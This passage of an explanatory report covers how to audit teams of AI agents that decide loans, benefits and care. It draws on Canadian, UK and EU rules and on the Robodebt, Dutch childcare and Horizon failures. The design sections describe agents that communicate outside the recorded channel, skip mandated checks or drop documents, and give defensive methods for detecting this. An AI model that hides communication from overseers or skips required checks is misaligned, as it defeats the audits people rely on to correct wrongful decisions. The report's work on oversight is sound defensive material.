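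In an invented example, a benefits system has 90 risk points and 62 points for protective measures:

```
62 / 77 = 80.5%, so the 15% deduction applies
90 × 0.85 = 76.5
76.5 / 169 = 45.3%, which is Level II
```

With 61 points for protective measures, the department would miss the 80% mark and score 90 / 169, or 53.3%, which is Level III. The 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* allows a Level II system to decide without direct human involvement but requires a human to make the final decision at Level III. One point can therefore determine whether a person makes the final decision on somebody's benefit. An auditor should check the answers behind a score just under a boundary.

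Another weakness in the scoring is the instruction to choose the lowest-scoring option when a department does not know an answer. This is cautious for protective measures, but for risks it benefits departments that know less. A department that doesn't know how an outside supplier's agent uses personal data could get a lower risk score than one that has found out.

The required explanation also depends on the level. At the lowest level, the department can publish a general explanation of common results, but at higher levels it must give the person a meaningful explanation with every refusal of a benefit or service. Outside experts must review systems at Levels II to IV, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*. The government's *Progress on AI in government* explains that a 2025 amendment strengthened the directive's rules on transparency,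 testing and the accountability of senior officials.

The most useful part of the 2023 text for auditors covers proprietary software. The department must hold every released version of the components it uses, and the government must keep the right to test them and to let outsiders audit them. An auditor could then replay an old decision with the model that made it. Suppliers of hosted models rarely hand over their models, so a department that uses one may be unable to comply fully.

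### The United Kingdom and the European Union

Under the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, British government departments have to publish a record of each algorithmic tool that significantly influences decisions affecting the public. The record describes the tool's purpose, its data, its place in the decision process and the human oversight. This duty comes from government policy, not an act of Parliament. A claimant can learn from the record that agents may have handled the case and whom to ask about them, but not what the agents did.

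The UK loosened its law on fully automated decisions on 5 February 2026. Such decisions are now generally lawful if the organisation provides safeguards, according to Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*. The organisation must tell people about the decision and let them respond, contest it and obtain human intervention. The law firm Littler explains that the main restriction now covers significant decisions based wholly or partly on especially sensitive data. That includes health data, so the restriction still matters for disability benefits.

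The looser rules do not give a public body new decision-making powers. If a statute assigns a decision to an official, the body must still show that the official, or someone allowed to act for them, made it.

A decision counts as fully automated if no human had "meaningful" involvement in it. Kennedys' *The UK DUA Act’s Reform Pillars* advises organisations to watch for regulations that may define "meaningful". Until then, an agency that claims a human was involved needs evidence of what that person did.

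The EU's AI Act classes a system as high-risk if public authorities use it to evaluate whether people are eligible for essential benefits and services, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim those benefits and services. Public bodies must assess the effects on fundamental rights before they first use such a system. They also have the same logging and explanation duties as lenders. Like the rules for lenders, these apply from December 2027.

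The Act exempts some work that only prepares a decision, but not if the system profiles people. Profiling includes automatically evaluating someone's economic situation, so an agency would find it hard to claim the exemption for a team of agents that works out a claimant's income to judge eligibility.

### Robodebt

Three well-known failures show what happens when a public body lacks this evidence. All three involved systems far simpler than AI agents.

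From 2015, Australia's Robodebt scheme compared the income people had reported to the benefits agency with their tax records. Benefits depended on fortnightly income, but the tax records often gave only a total for a longer period, such as a year. If people did not supply further details, the system spread the total evenly across the fortnights in that period.

Suppose a woman earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and correctly claimed benefits for the other half. Her annual income was 13 × A$2,000, or A$26,000. Averaged over 26 fortnights, that is A$1,000 a fortnight, even for those when she earned nothing. The system would flag her as having hidden income and owing money.

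The agency had no record of her actual income in each fortnight. It expected people to find payslips that could be years old, although the agency had to prove the debt. The Federal Court found in 2021 that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.7 billion from about 433,000 people. A royal commission called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal" in 2023.

A complete log of Australia's Robodebt scheme would have shown every calculation and no malfunction, because the fault was in the rule for averaging income, which the law did not support. Government lawyers had raised doubts about averaging in 2014, before the scheme began. An auditor of a team of agents should therefore ask for the legal advice on each rule in the agents' instructions, as well as the record of how the agents applied it.

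Appeals did not stop the scheme either. From 2017, some tribunal members ruled that averaging did not prove a debt. The agency did not challenge those rulings in a higher court, and it kept using the method on other people until late 2019. An agency should record the reason for every successful appeal and search for other decisions with the same fault.

### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

For years, the Dutch tax authority wrongly treated parents who claimed childcare benefits as fraudsters. Some had to repay tens of thousands of euros over small errors, such as a missing signature. The government has since recognised more than 30,000 affected parents, up from an early estimate of about 26,000.

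From 2013, the authority used a model that gave applications a risk score, and officials examined the highest-scoring ones by hand. The officials did not see why an application had scored highly, so they could not tell the parents. Parents who asked for their files often received incomplete ones or pages that were largely blacked out.

In 2020, a parliamentary committee concluded that the authorities had violated fundamental principles of the rule of law and that the parents had suffered "unprecedented injustice". The data protection authority found that the tax authority had used nationality unlawfully, including in the risk model.

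Human review did not protect the parents, partly because the reviewers did not know what they were meant to check. The same can happen if one agent sends another a case marked "high risk" without the facts that led to the label. The handoff should include those facts, and the agency should keep them even if it later clears the person.

### Horizon and the presumption that computers work

The UK Post Office prosecuted branch managers because its accounting software, Horizon, showed shortfalls that often did not exist. Dillon's *Government considers ending ‘computer is right’ rule following Horizon scandal* puts the number of wrongful convictions at over 900. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) also prosecuted about 100 branch managers for benefit fraud, with the Post Office's support, according to Computer Weekly's *‘It beggars belief’ as DWP ‘drags its heels’ over subpostmaster prosecutions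 reviews* (2026).

The courts often lacked the underlying transaction data and the records of known faults. Defendants also did not know that staff at Fujitsu, the supplier, could change branch accounts remotely. The High Court found in 2019 that errors in Horizon could cause false shortfalls. In 2021, the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions, finding that the Post Office had failed to investigate and disclose evidence properly. Parliament overturned most of the remaining convictions in 2024.

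English criminal courts presume that a computer was operating correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary, as the Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) explains. A 1984 law required prosecutors to show that the computer had been working properly, but Parliament repealed that rule in 1999. A defendant who suspects a fault now has to find evidence of it in a system that somebody else controls.

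The presumption remains in force after the latest attempt to remove it. In March 2026, members of the House of Lords proposed replacing it with a test of reliability whenever a party reasonably challenged computer evidence. They withdrew the amendment after discussions with the minister, according to Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026). One supporter, Lord Arbuthnot, expected the government to change the Criminal Procedure Rules, which govern how criminal cases are run, but said this would leave the presumption in place.

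The presumption that a computer was working properly does not establish that a team of agents produced an accurate output. A language model can leave out a payslip, and so produce a false output, while the computer works as usual. A court would learn more from the inputs and outputs of each handoff than from an assurance that the system was running normally.

Baroness Kidron asked in the same debate how people could challenge a computer's evidence without proper access to the system that produced it (Parallel Parliament). It would help if an outside body held a summary hash of the audit record, because the agency could not then rewrite the record secretly. People would still need the right to see the record and an expert to interpret it.

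The records also have to last. Lord Beamish told the Lords that when he first raised the case of Capture, an accounting system older than Horizon, the Post Office said it had no information about it. Campaigners and former users had to piece together how it worked.

### Whether these duties are too heavy

Agencies that make millions of decisions may object that they cannot document and review each one as thoroughly as a court case. For human review, the objection is serious. If officials spend 10 minutes on each of a million decisions a year, the reviews take about 167,000 hours, or the work of roughly 100 full-time employees. An agency that has just lost staff may not have that many people to spare, and claimants with urgent needs would wait longer for payment.

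The objection is much weaker for records, which software writes automatically and cheaply. Written reasons and copies of the original documents add little work if the agency designs them into the system from the start.

Agencies can also concentrate human review on the decisions that hurt people. Suppose the agents may grant a benefit but not refuse one, and 15% of the million cases would end in refusal. Spending twenty minutes on each of those cases would take 50,000 hours, which is work for about 30 employees. Each refused claimant would get twice as much attention, with less than a third of the staff. The agency would still have to check a sample of the approvals, since agents can underpay people or pay people who don't qualify.

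A similar dispute concerns computer evidence in court. Ministers worry that prosecutors would have to prove the reliability of every computer, now that nearly all evidence passes through one. The Lords' amendment was meant to avoid this by requiring proof only after a reasonable challenge. Lord Arbuthnot pointed out that France, Germany and India all have stricter rules and that their criminal courts still function.

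Scale also strengthens the case for these duties. A mistaken rule in an agent's instructions affects everyone it applies to in the same way from the first day, whereas an official who misunderstands the law may wrong a few hundred people before a colleague notices. Checking whether the law supports the rule takes about as much work for ten people as for 433,000.

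## Designing a team of agents whose decisions can be audited

The rules for banks, hospitals and public bodies specify what an organisation must be able to show after a decision, but leave most of the design to whoever builds the team of agents. The engineers' early choices limit what an auditor can find out.

### How many agents, and which one decides

The simplest way to make a team of agents easier to audit is to use fewer agents. In the loan example, ordinary software could do the work of the income, policy and decision agents exactly. The bank needs language models only to read the applicant's papers, look for fraud and find the income figure in the tax return. With three agents instead of six, there are fewer handoffs where a payslip can be lost, and the auditor can recompute the software's results.

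Using more agents does have advantages. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), notes that an organisation can give each specialised agent its own tools and permissions. For example, a document agent that cannot send email cannot leak payslips by email. A separate checking agent also catches mistakes. If the document agent omits a payslip from 2% of files and the checking agent catches 90% of these errors, 0.2% of files will still contain the error.

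Whether a team gets better results than a single agent depends on the task. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), a study by researchers from Google and MIT, compared single agents with several kinds of team. On financial analysis, which splits into independent parts, teams with a coordinating agent scored about 81% higher than a single agent. On planning tasks in which each step depends on the last, every kind of team scored 39% to 70% lower than a single agent. The models tested are now old, so a bank should run its own comparison.

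Suppose the bank gives 500 past applications to the team and to a single agent. The team gets 485 right and the single agent 480. The team alone is right on 12 applications, and the single agent alone on 7. Tossing a coin for each of these 19 would produce a split at least that uneven about 36% of the time. This is weak evidence for the team, and the bank would probably do better with one agent and some ordinary software. An agent in a team already in use is probably unnecessary if replays without it almost always reach the same outcome and it catches no errors.

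If several agents remain, the bank has to decide which one, if any, makes the decision. It can let the agents gather and check facts while fixed rules produce the outcome. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) describe controls of this kind as "execution boundaries", which separate a model's reasoning from the fixed actions of the surrounding system. Members of the consortium, a forum of firms and regulators, thought the technical means for setting such limits were increasingly well established. Fixed rules work well for a debt-to-income limit but badly for a hardship decision, because the law may require individual judgement. If staff make a growing number of exceptions by hand, that is a sign that a rule is no longer suitable.

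A single named agent can weigh facts that no rule covers, so the auditor has one input to examine and one step to replay. The bank should test the agent by giving it the same findings in a different order. If its proposals change, something other than the facts is influencing it.

Open deliberation, in which all the agents discuss the case until they agree, may help with ambiguous evidence such as an unusual set of symptoms, but it is the hardest design to audit. If each of six agents writes to the other five in three rounds, the auditor has 90 messages to read, compared with five handoffs in a simple chain. If agents change their answers without new facts, as some of the medical teams did, the deliberation is going wrong. A hospital that wants several opinions can instead have each agent answer separately and pass all the answers to the doctor or a named agent. This preserves any disagreement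 between the agents.

### A fixed order of work

IMDA describes three simple arrangements. Agents can work one after another, a supervising agent can call on specialists, or a "swarm" of agents can work at the same time and hand over to one another when needed. IMDA suggests the swarm for open-ended tasks and the sequential arrangement for well-defined tasks with clear steps. Handling a loan or benefit claim is usually a well-defined task.

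When agents work in a fixed order, a missing step is obvious, and the software can refuse to continue without it. A fixed order also keeps the number of routes through the team small, so an auditor can test the whole process with a manageable sample. If 1,000 applications follow three routes, finding no errors in 300 files from each route would indicate that its error rate is below about 1%. If they follow 140 routes, most routes will have only a few files, and the auditor will learn very little about any of them.

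The drawback is rigidity. An illegible payslip may need an extra step, and a team that cannot take one will either fail or guess. The bank can allow a short list of extra steps, such as asking the applicant for a better copy, and send anything else to a person. It should track how many applications leave the standard route. A sudden increase may mean that the agents are mishandling a new kind of document, or that an engineer has changed an instruction without telling anyone.

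### Handoffs that account for everything

Agents can hand over work in free text or in a fixed format. With a fixed format, the software can check a message before it delivers it. For the loan, the format might require the document agent to list every file the applicant uploaded as either used or left out, with a reason for each omission:

```
files uploaded = files used + files left out
```

The upload portal supplies the total file count, so the document agent can't make the numbers match by leaving out a file. If the $500 payslip is on neither of the agent's lists, the software stops the handoff. The rule would not catch an agent that listed the payslip but read $500 as $50.

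Each figure should also include a reference to its source page so that the next agent can go back to the original. Srinivasan argues that regulators should also require every handoff record to identify the company that built the agent, because the law cannot assign responsibility to a developer the record does not identify.

The one advantage of free text is that it can carry a concern the form's designers did not foresee. The hormone agent's remark about the two dates might not have fitted any field. A good format therefore includes one open field for concerns, whose contents later agents are not allowed to delete or shorten. The designers should read a sample of these entries. If agents keep putting figures there, the format lacks a field for them. If nearly every entry is "none", the agents may be filling in the field by habit.

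### One channel, and duties that the software enforces

All messages, tool calls and uses of shared memory should pass through one recorded channel, with every version of a shared note preserved. Nian and colleagues explain that only a program that sits between the agents and their tools can make a protected record of each action as it happens. Before the team runs, an inspector can examine the code but not the behaviour, and afterwards nobody can recreate evidence that the software didn't capture.

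A single channel is also a single point of failure, so the bank has to decide what the agents should do when the recorder breaks down. The bank can stop them, which delays applicants, or let them continue, which produces decisions that nobody can audit. Stopping is right for loan refusals, but a hospital might let an urgent warning through and mark the gap in the record.

To find out whether agents communicate outside the recorded channel, the bank can place a made-up phrase in a test file that only one agent may open. If the phrase appears in another agent's work and no recorded message contained it, there is a side channel. The bank should also separate shared memory by applicant, unless it has a specific reason to let one case inform another.

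The bank also has to choose how to enforce each agent's duties. The checking agent is a language model, so it may not follow an instruction to open the tax return. IMDA distinguishes such instructions from structural and rule-based controls. A structural control would withhold the file from the decision agent until the record contained a comparison with the tax return. The comparison could still be poor, but the team could not skip it unnoticed.

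A written duty is enforceable only if it specifies who must act, what triggers the duty, what evidence shows that the agent fulfilled it, and what happens if that evidence is missing. Writing duties takes time from people who know the lending rules, and every extra duty slows the team down. Too many duties lead to checks that are recorded but not properly carried out. If 5,000 comparisons in a row have found no discrepancy, the bank should give the checking agent a file with a known mismatch to test whether it detects it.

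### Keeping the old team available

To replay old decisions, the bank should keep the models, instructions and tool results behind each decision for as long as someone can challenge it, which is usually five years for a US lender.

The safest option is to run a model on the bank's own computers. A model with 400 billion parameters at one byte each takes up 400 gigabytes, which costs $8 a month to store at two cents per gigabyte. Running it again requires expensive hardware, but the bank can rent that for a few days when a case requires it. The bigger drawback is that a model the bank can run itself may be less capable than the best hosted one.

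With a hosted model, much depends on the contract. A bank should ask for these terms:

- a fixed model version for each agent, with no silent updates
- at least six months' notice before the supplier withdraws a version
- access to withdrawn versions for replays while decisions remain open to challenge
- supplier logs for the same period, with deletion suspended after a complaint
- delivery of those logs within a set number of days, including logs held by subcontractors
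- permission to show the supplier's information to a court or supervisor

Large suppliers may reject some of these, particularly access to old versions. The bank can then use the notice period to replay its disputed cases. With 120 open complaints, 40 runs for each and 60 model calls per run, it would need to make 288,000 calls before the model is withdrawn. It cannot replay the disputed cases of applicants who have not complained yet. A model that may disappear in a year is therefore a poor choice for decisions that could ruin someone.

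Buyers also need evidence about the supplier's controls. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, published a draft in June 2026 called *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*. It advises firms to check how far a supplier's product allows effective human oversight, and how much oversight the supplier provides when it releases an update. Nian and colleagues propose an "Auditability Card", a short standard description of what an auditor can recover from an agent system. Their tests of six prominent open-source projects produced 617 security findings, so a buyer has reason to ask for more than a supplier's assurance.

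None of this helps if the stored copies do not work, so the bank should try to restore ten old decisions every month. If two fail, the bank needs to fix a contract or a backup while there is still time.

### How well people catch the errors

Nearly every organisation described so far relies on a person to approve what the agents propose. Experiments with other kinds of AI give reason to doubt that this catches most errors.

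In an experiment published in *Radiology* in 2023, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate mammograms with suggestions that the radiologists believed came from an AI system. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 46% when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists fell from 80% to 20%. All of them could see the images and could have ignored the suggestions.

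The effect of time pressure is less clear. Emely Rosbach and colleagues (2024) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the share of tumour cells in tissue images. In 7% of cases, wrong advice from an AI system led an expert to abandon a correct estimate. A time limit did not make this happen more often, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

People who review many cases miss errors partly because the errors are rare. In a 2005 study in *Nature* by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, volunteers searched cluttered images for a tool. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. The study didn't involve AI, but a loan officer who sees one wrong income figure in 50 files is in a similar position, and will find it harder to stay alert as the agents improve.

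None of these experiments tested people who approve the work of a team of agents. Their task may well be harder, because a radiologist sees the scan itself, whereas the loan officer sees a ratio that five agents have already processed.

A weak reviewer can even make matters worse. Suppose the agents propose 10,000 outcomes, of which 200 are wrong. The reviewer catches 30% of the errors, or 60, and mistakenly overturns 1% of the 9,800 correct proposals:

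```
errors without review = 200
errors with review    = (200 − 60) + 98 = 238
```

In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues combined the results of 106 experiments and found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. But working together helped when the person alone was the better judge, so a bank should ask officers to review the decisions they judge better than the agents do.

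### Whether to keep the sign-off

Regulators have begun to share these doubts. *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) reported in May that executives at the Bank of England and the FSB thought it more important to retain overall accountability. Firms had already raised the problem in the Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026), from February, where participants described the rise of agents as a challenge to the idea of a human in the loop. At the consortium's June meeting, members said that human approval may not be practical in all contexts and suggested more use of wargaming, in which a firm simulates adverse events to see how its systems respond.

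The objection is strong against having a loan officer approve every output, which gives the bank someone to blame but does very little for the applicant. Making one manager answerable for the whole process puts responsibility on someone who, unlike the loan officer, can change the agents, the workload and the checks.

But a manager who is accountable for the process cannot call back a payment. Staff who find a wrong refusal in next month's sample check can reverse it, but they cannot recover money sent to a fraudster or undo an operation on the wrong patient. This is the best argument for keeping a person at irreversible steps, and Singapore's IMDA and the FSB have both accepted it in some form. IMDA considers continuous human oversight of everything impractical at scale and recommends approval at "significant checkpoints", such as high-stakes or irreversible actions. The FSB's final guidance,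 published in October, calls for more intensive oversight of riskier uses and clear triggers for when agents must seek approval, according to The Express Tribune's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026). The FSB also dropped its draft advice to treat agents as "synthetic employees", on the grounds that they do not reason like humans.

Even the irreversible steps alone can be too many for a person to approve. In the simulated shop that Canale and Soulis built, the agent was about to take an irreversible action, such as sending an email or making a refund, an average of 17 times per run. Seventeen approval requests per case would soon wear out a reviewer. A bank can group several actions into one request, or let software approve small ones within fixed limits.

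A bank can reverse a refusal, but an applicant who loses a house while waiting for the correction does not get it back. It therefore makes sense to have a person review refusals too, but only if that person has enough time for each one. Reviewing 200 refusals a day takes 40 minutes at 12 seconds each, and 20 hours, or about three officers, at six minutes each. If fixed checks settle the simple cases and officers see only the 40 refusals with conflicting documents or a ratio near the limit, one officer can review them in four hours. The bank should have someone recheck a random sample of the other 160 from the original documents.

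### What shows that a review was real

The FSB draft defines oversight as meaningful when a person has "sufficient ability, authority, and incentive to intervene". The record of the loan refusal contains only a signature and a time. Nobody could open the payslips, add them up and compare the total in 12 seconds, so a real review is very unlikely. Even a time of 12 minutes would not prove that the officer reviewed the case, because the officer might have spent most of it on the telephone.

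The bank would have much better evidence if it asked for something the officer could not produce without doing the work. It can show the officer the payslips first, ask for the total monthly income, and reveal the agents' proposal only afterwards. If the officer had entered $5,000, the mismatch with the agents' $4,500 would have triggered an alert. This order also helps protect the officer from being influenced by a wrong suggestion. It takes perhaps two minutes per file.

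| Condition | What the record should contain | What the officer's 12 seconds leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Ability | Documents opened, what the screen showed, the officer's own income figure | Whether the officer saw any payslip |
| Authority | The options available and what happened to earlier objections | Whether the officer could have approved the loan |
| Incentive | Number of files that day, time targets, any penalty for disagreeing | Whether the bank expected 12 seconds |
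| Judgement | A reason in the officer's own words, written before signing | Why the officer agreed |

An auditor should also look at many reviews together. IMDA recommends monitoring how often people override agents and how fast they respond, and the FSB draft recommends investigating reviewers who approve everything. If 2% of proposals are wrong and officers catch every error, the chance of 400 files without an override is 0.03% (0.98⁴⁰⁰). A bank with that record has either unusually good agents or officers who don't check the files. It can find out which by adding test files with known errors to the officers' queue, while making sure no real applicant is affected.

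The bank should tell officers that it does this, and should not punish them for single misses. Tracking every keystroke would add little evidence and would encourage officers to look busy. Better screens will not help much if officers receive bonuses for the number of files they complete.

### An audit drill

A bank can test whether its records are good enough by running an audit drill before a real complaint arrives. One group plants known faults in copies of past applications, and a second group, the auditors, has to explain each outcome using only the records. The bank measures how many faults the auditors find, how long they take and how often they blame the wrong party.

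The planters should create faults by changing what happens to the agents, for example by blocking a message or removing a page. If they write a mistake into an agent's text, the auditors may recognise the style. The drill also needs files without faults, or auditors will learn to expect a fault in every file. Canale and Soulis mixed successful runs with failed ones for this reason, but 18 of their 25 successful runs came from a model that produced none of the failures, so a supervisor could in principle have recognised those runs by their style. The bank should therefore use the same agent versions to produce both kinds of file. It should replay each planted fault to confirm that it changes the outcome, and use the written duties to decide the right answers in advance.

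In this invented drill, the auditors receive 40 files, of which 24 contain one fault each.

| Type of file | Files | Auditors reported a fault | Named the right party | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropped document | 6 | 5 | 5 | 40 minutes |
| Skipped check | 6 | 6 | 6 | 15 minutes |
| Undelivered message | 6 | 3 | 2 | 95 minutes |
| Approval without review | 6 | 2 | 1 | 110 minutes |
| No fault | 16 | 3 | None to name | 50 minutes |

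The auditors found 16 of the 24 planted faults (67%), though with so few files the true rate could be anywhere from about 47% to 82%. They blamed somebody in 19 files and were wrong in 5 of them (26%). The rate of wrong accusations deserves as much attention as the detection rate, because a supplier could lose its contract or an officer their job over each one.

The rows are more useful than the totals. Start and end markers evidently make skipped checks easy to find. Auditors spend the longest on undelivered messages and empty approvals and still miss them, which suggests that the record lacks message receipts and doesn't show which documents officers open. The bank can add both and repeat the drill with new files. To check that better records caused any improvement, it should give half of the auditors the old records and half the new ones. If two auditors separately review each of 40 files,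 at an hour per file, the work takes 80 auditor-hours.

The consortium's workshop on unusual AI uses proposed four steps that fit such an exercise: identify the type of failure, detect how it shows up, establish the minimum evidence needed to diagnose it, and contain the failure with controls prepared in advance. The bank can use a drill to find that minimum by removing one field at a time from the records and seeing when the auditors start to miss the diagnosis.

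Results from a drill will look better than results from real audits. More than half of the drill files contain a fault, which keeps the auditors alert, and the auditors face only faults that somebody thought to plant. The bank can get a more realistic figure by slipping a few planted files into its ordinary audits.

### Singapore's framework and NIST's work on identity

IMDA published the current version of its framework in May 2026 and updated it in June, after feedback from more than 60 companies. It is guidance for any organisation that uses agents, whether it builds or buys them. It covers ways to limit risks in advance, human accountability, technical controls and users' responsibilities.

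The framework's most useful idea for a designer is to separate what an agent may do from how freely it may decide. The document agent in the loan example needs very little power to act or freedom to decide, since it reads files and follows a detailed procedure. An agent that pays out loans has more dangerous tools, even if it follows the same kind of procedure. The bank can reduce the risk by taking away a tool, which is usually easier to verify than a change to the instructions. The framework also recommends procedures for managing changes, because a small change can have a large effect in a complex system.

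The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is working on the narrower problem of establishing which agent did something and who allowed it to. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), NIST considered a demonstration of how existing identity standards could apply to agents. It asked the public about identification, permission, auditing and "non-repudiation", meaning evidence that prevents someone from later denying an action. A hospital whose five agents share one login could not answer any of these questions well about its own system.

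The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). By November, NIST had released a summary of the comments and was still asking for more, but it had not decided whether to build the demonstration (NIST, *Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*). A bank designing a team of agents today can use Singapore's framework to decide where to require human approval. For identity, the bank has to apply existing standards itself, for example by making each agent's permissions expire when its task ends.

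### Matching legal demands to design choices

| Legal demand | Design choice |
|---|---|
| Specific and accurate reasons for refusing a loan (US) | Fixed rules or one named agent produce the outcome |
| Automatic logging by high-risk systems (EU) | One recorded channel, including shared memory |
| An explanation of the procedure actually applied (EU) | A fixed order of work, and handoffs that list what the agents used and left out |
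| A basis that a clinician can check (US) | Separate answers with cited facts, and a field for unresolved concerns |
| A professional's review before refusing care (US) | A written duty that blocks the refusal until the reviewer has opened the patient's notes |
| A decision by the official who holds the power (public law) | Original documents first, the proposal second, and reasons in the official's own words |
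| A person's reply must reach whoever decides (public law) | The full reply stays attached to every summary, with receipts |
| Access to old versions for testing and audit (Canada) | Stored models and instructions, and contract terms for hosted models |
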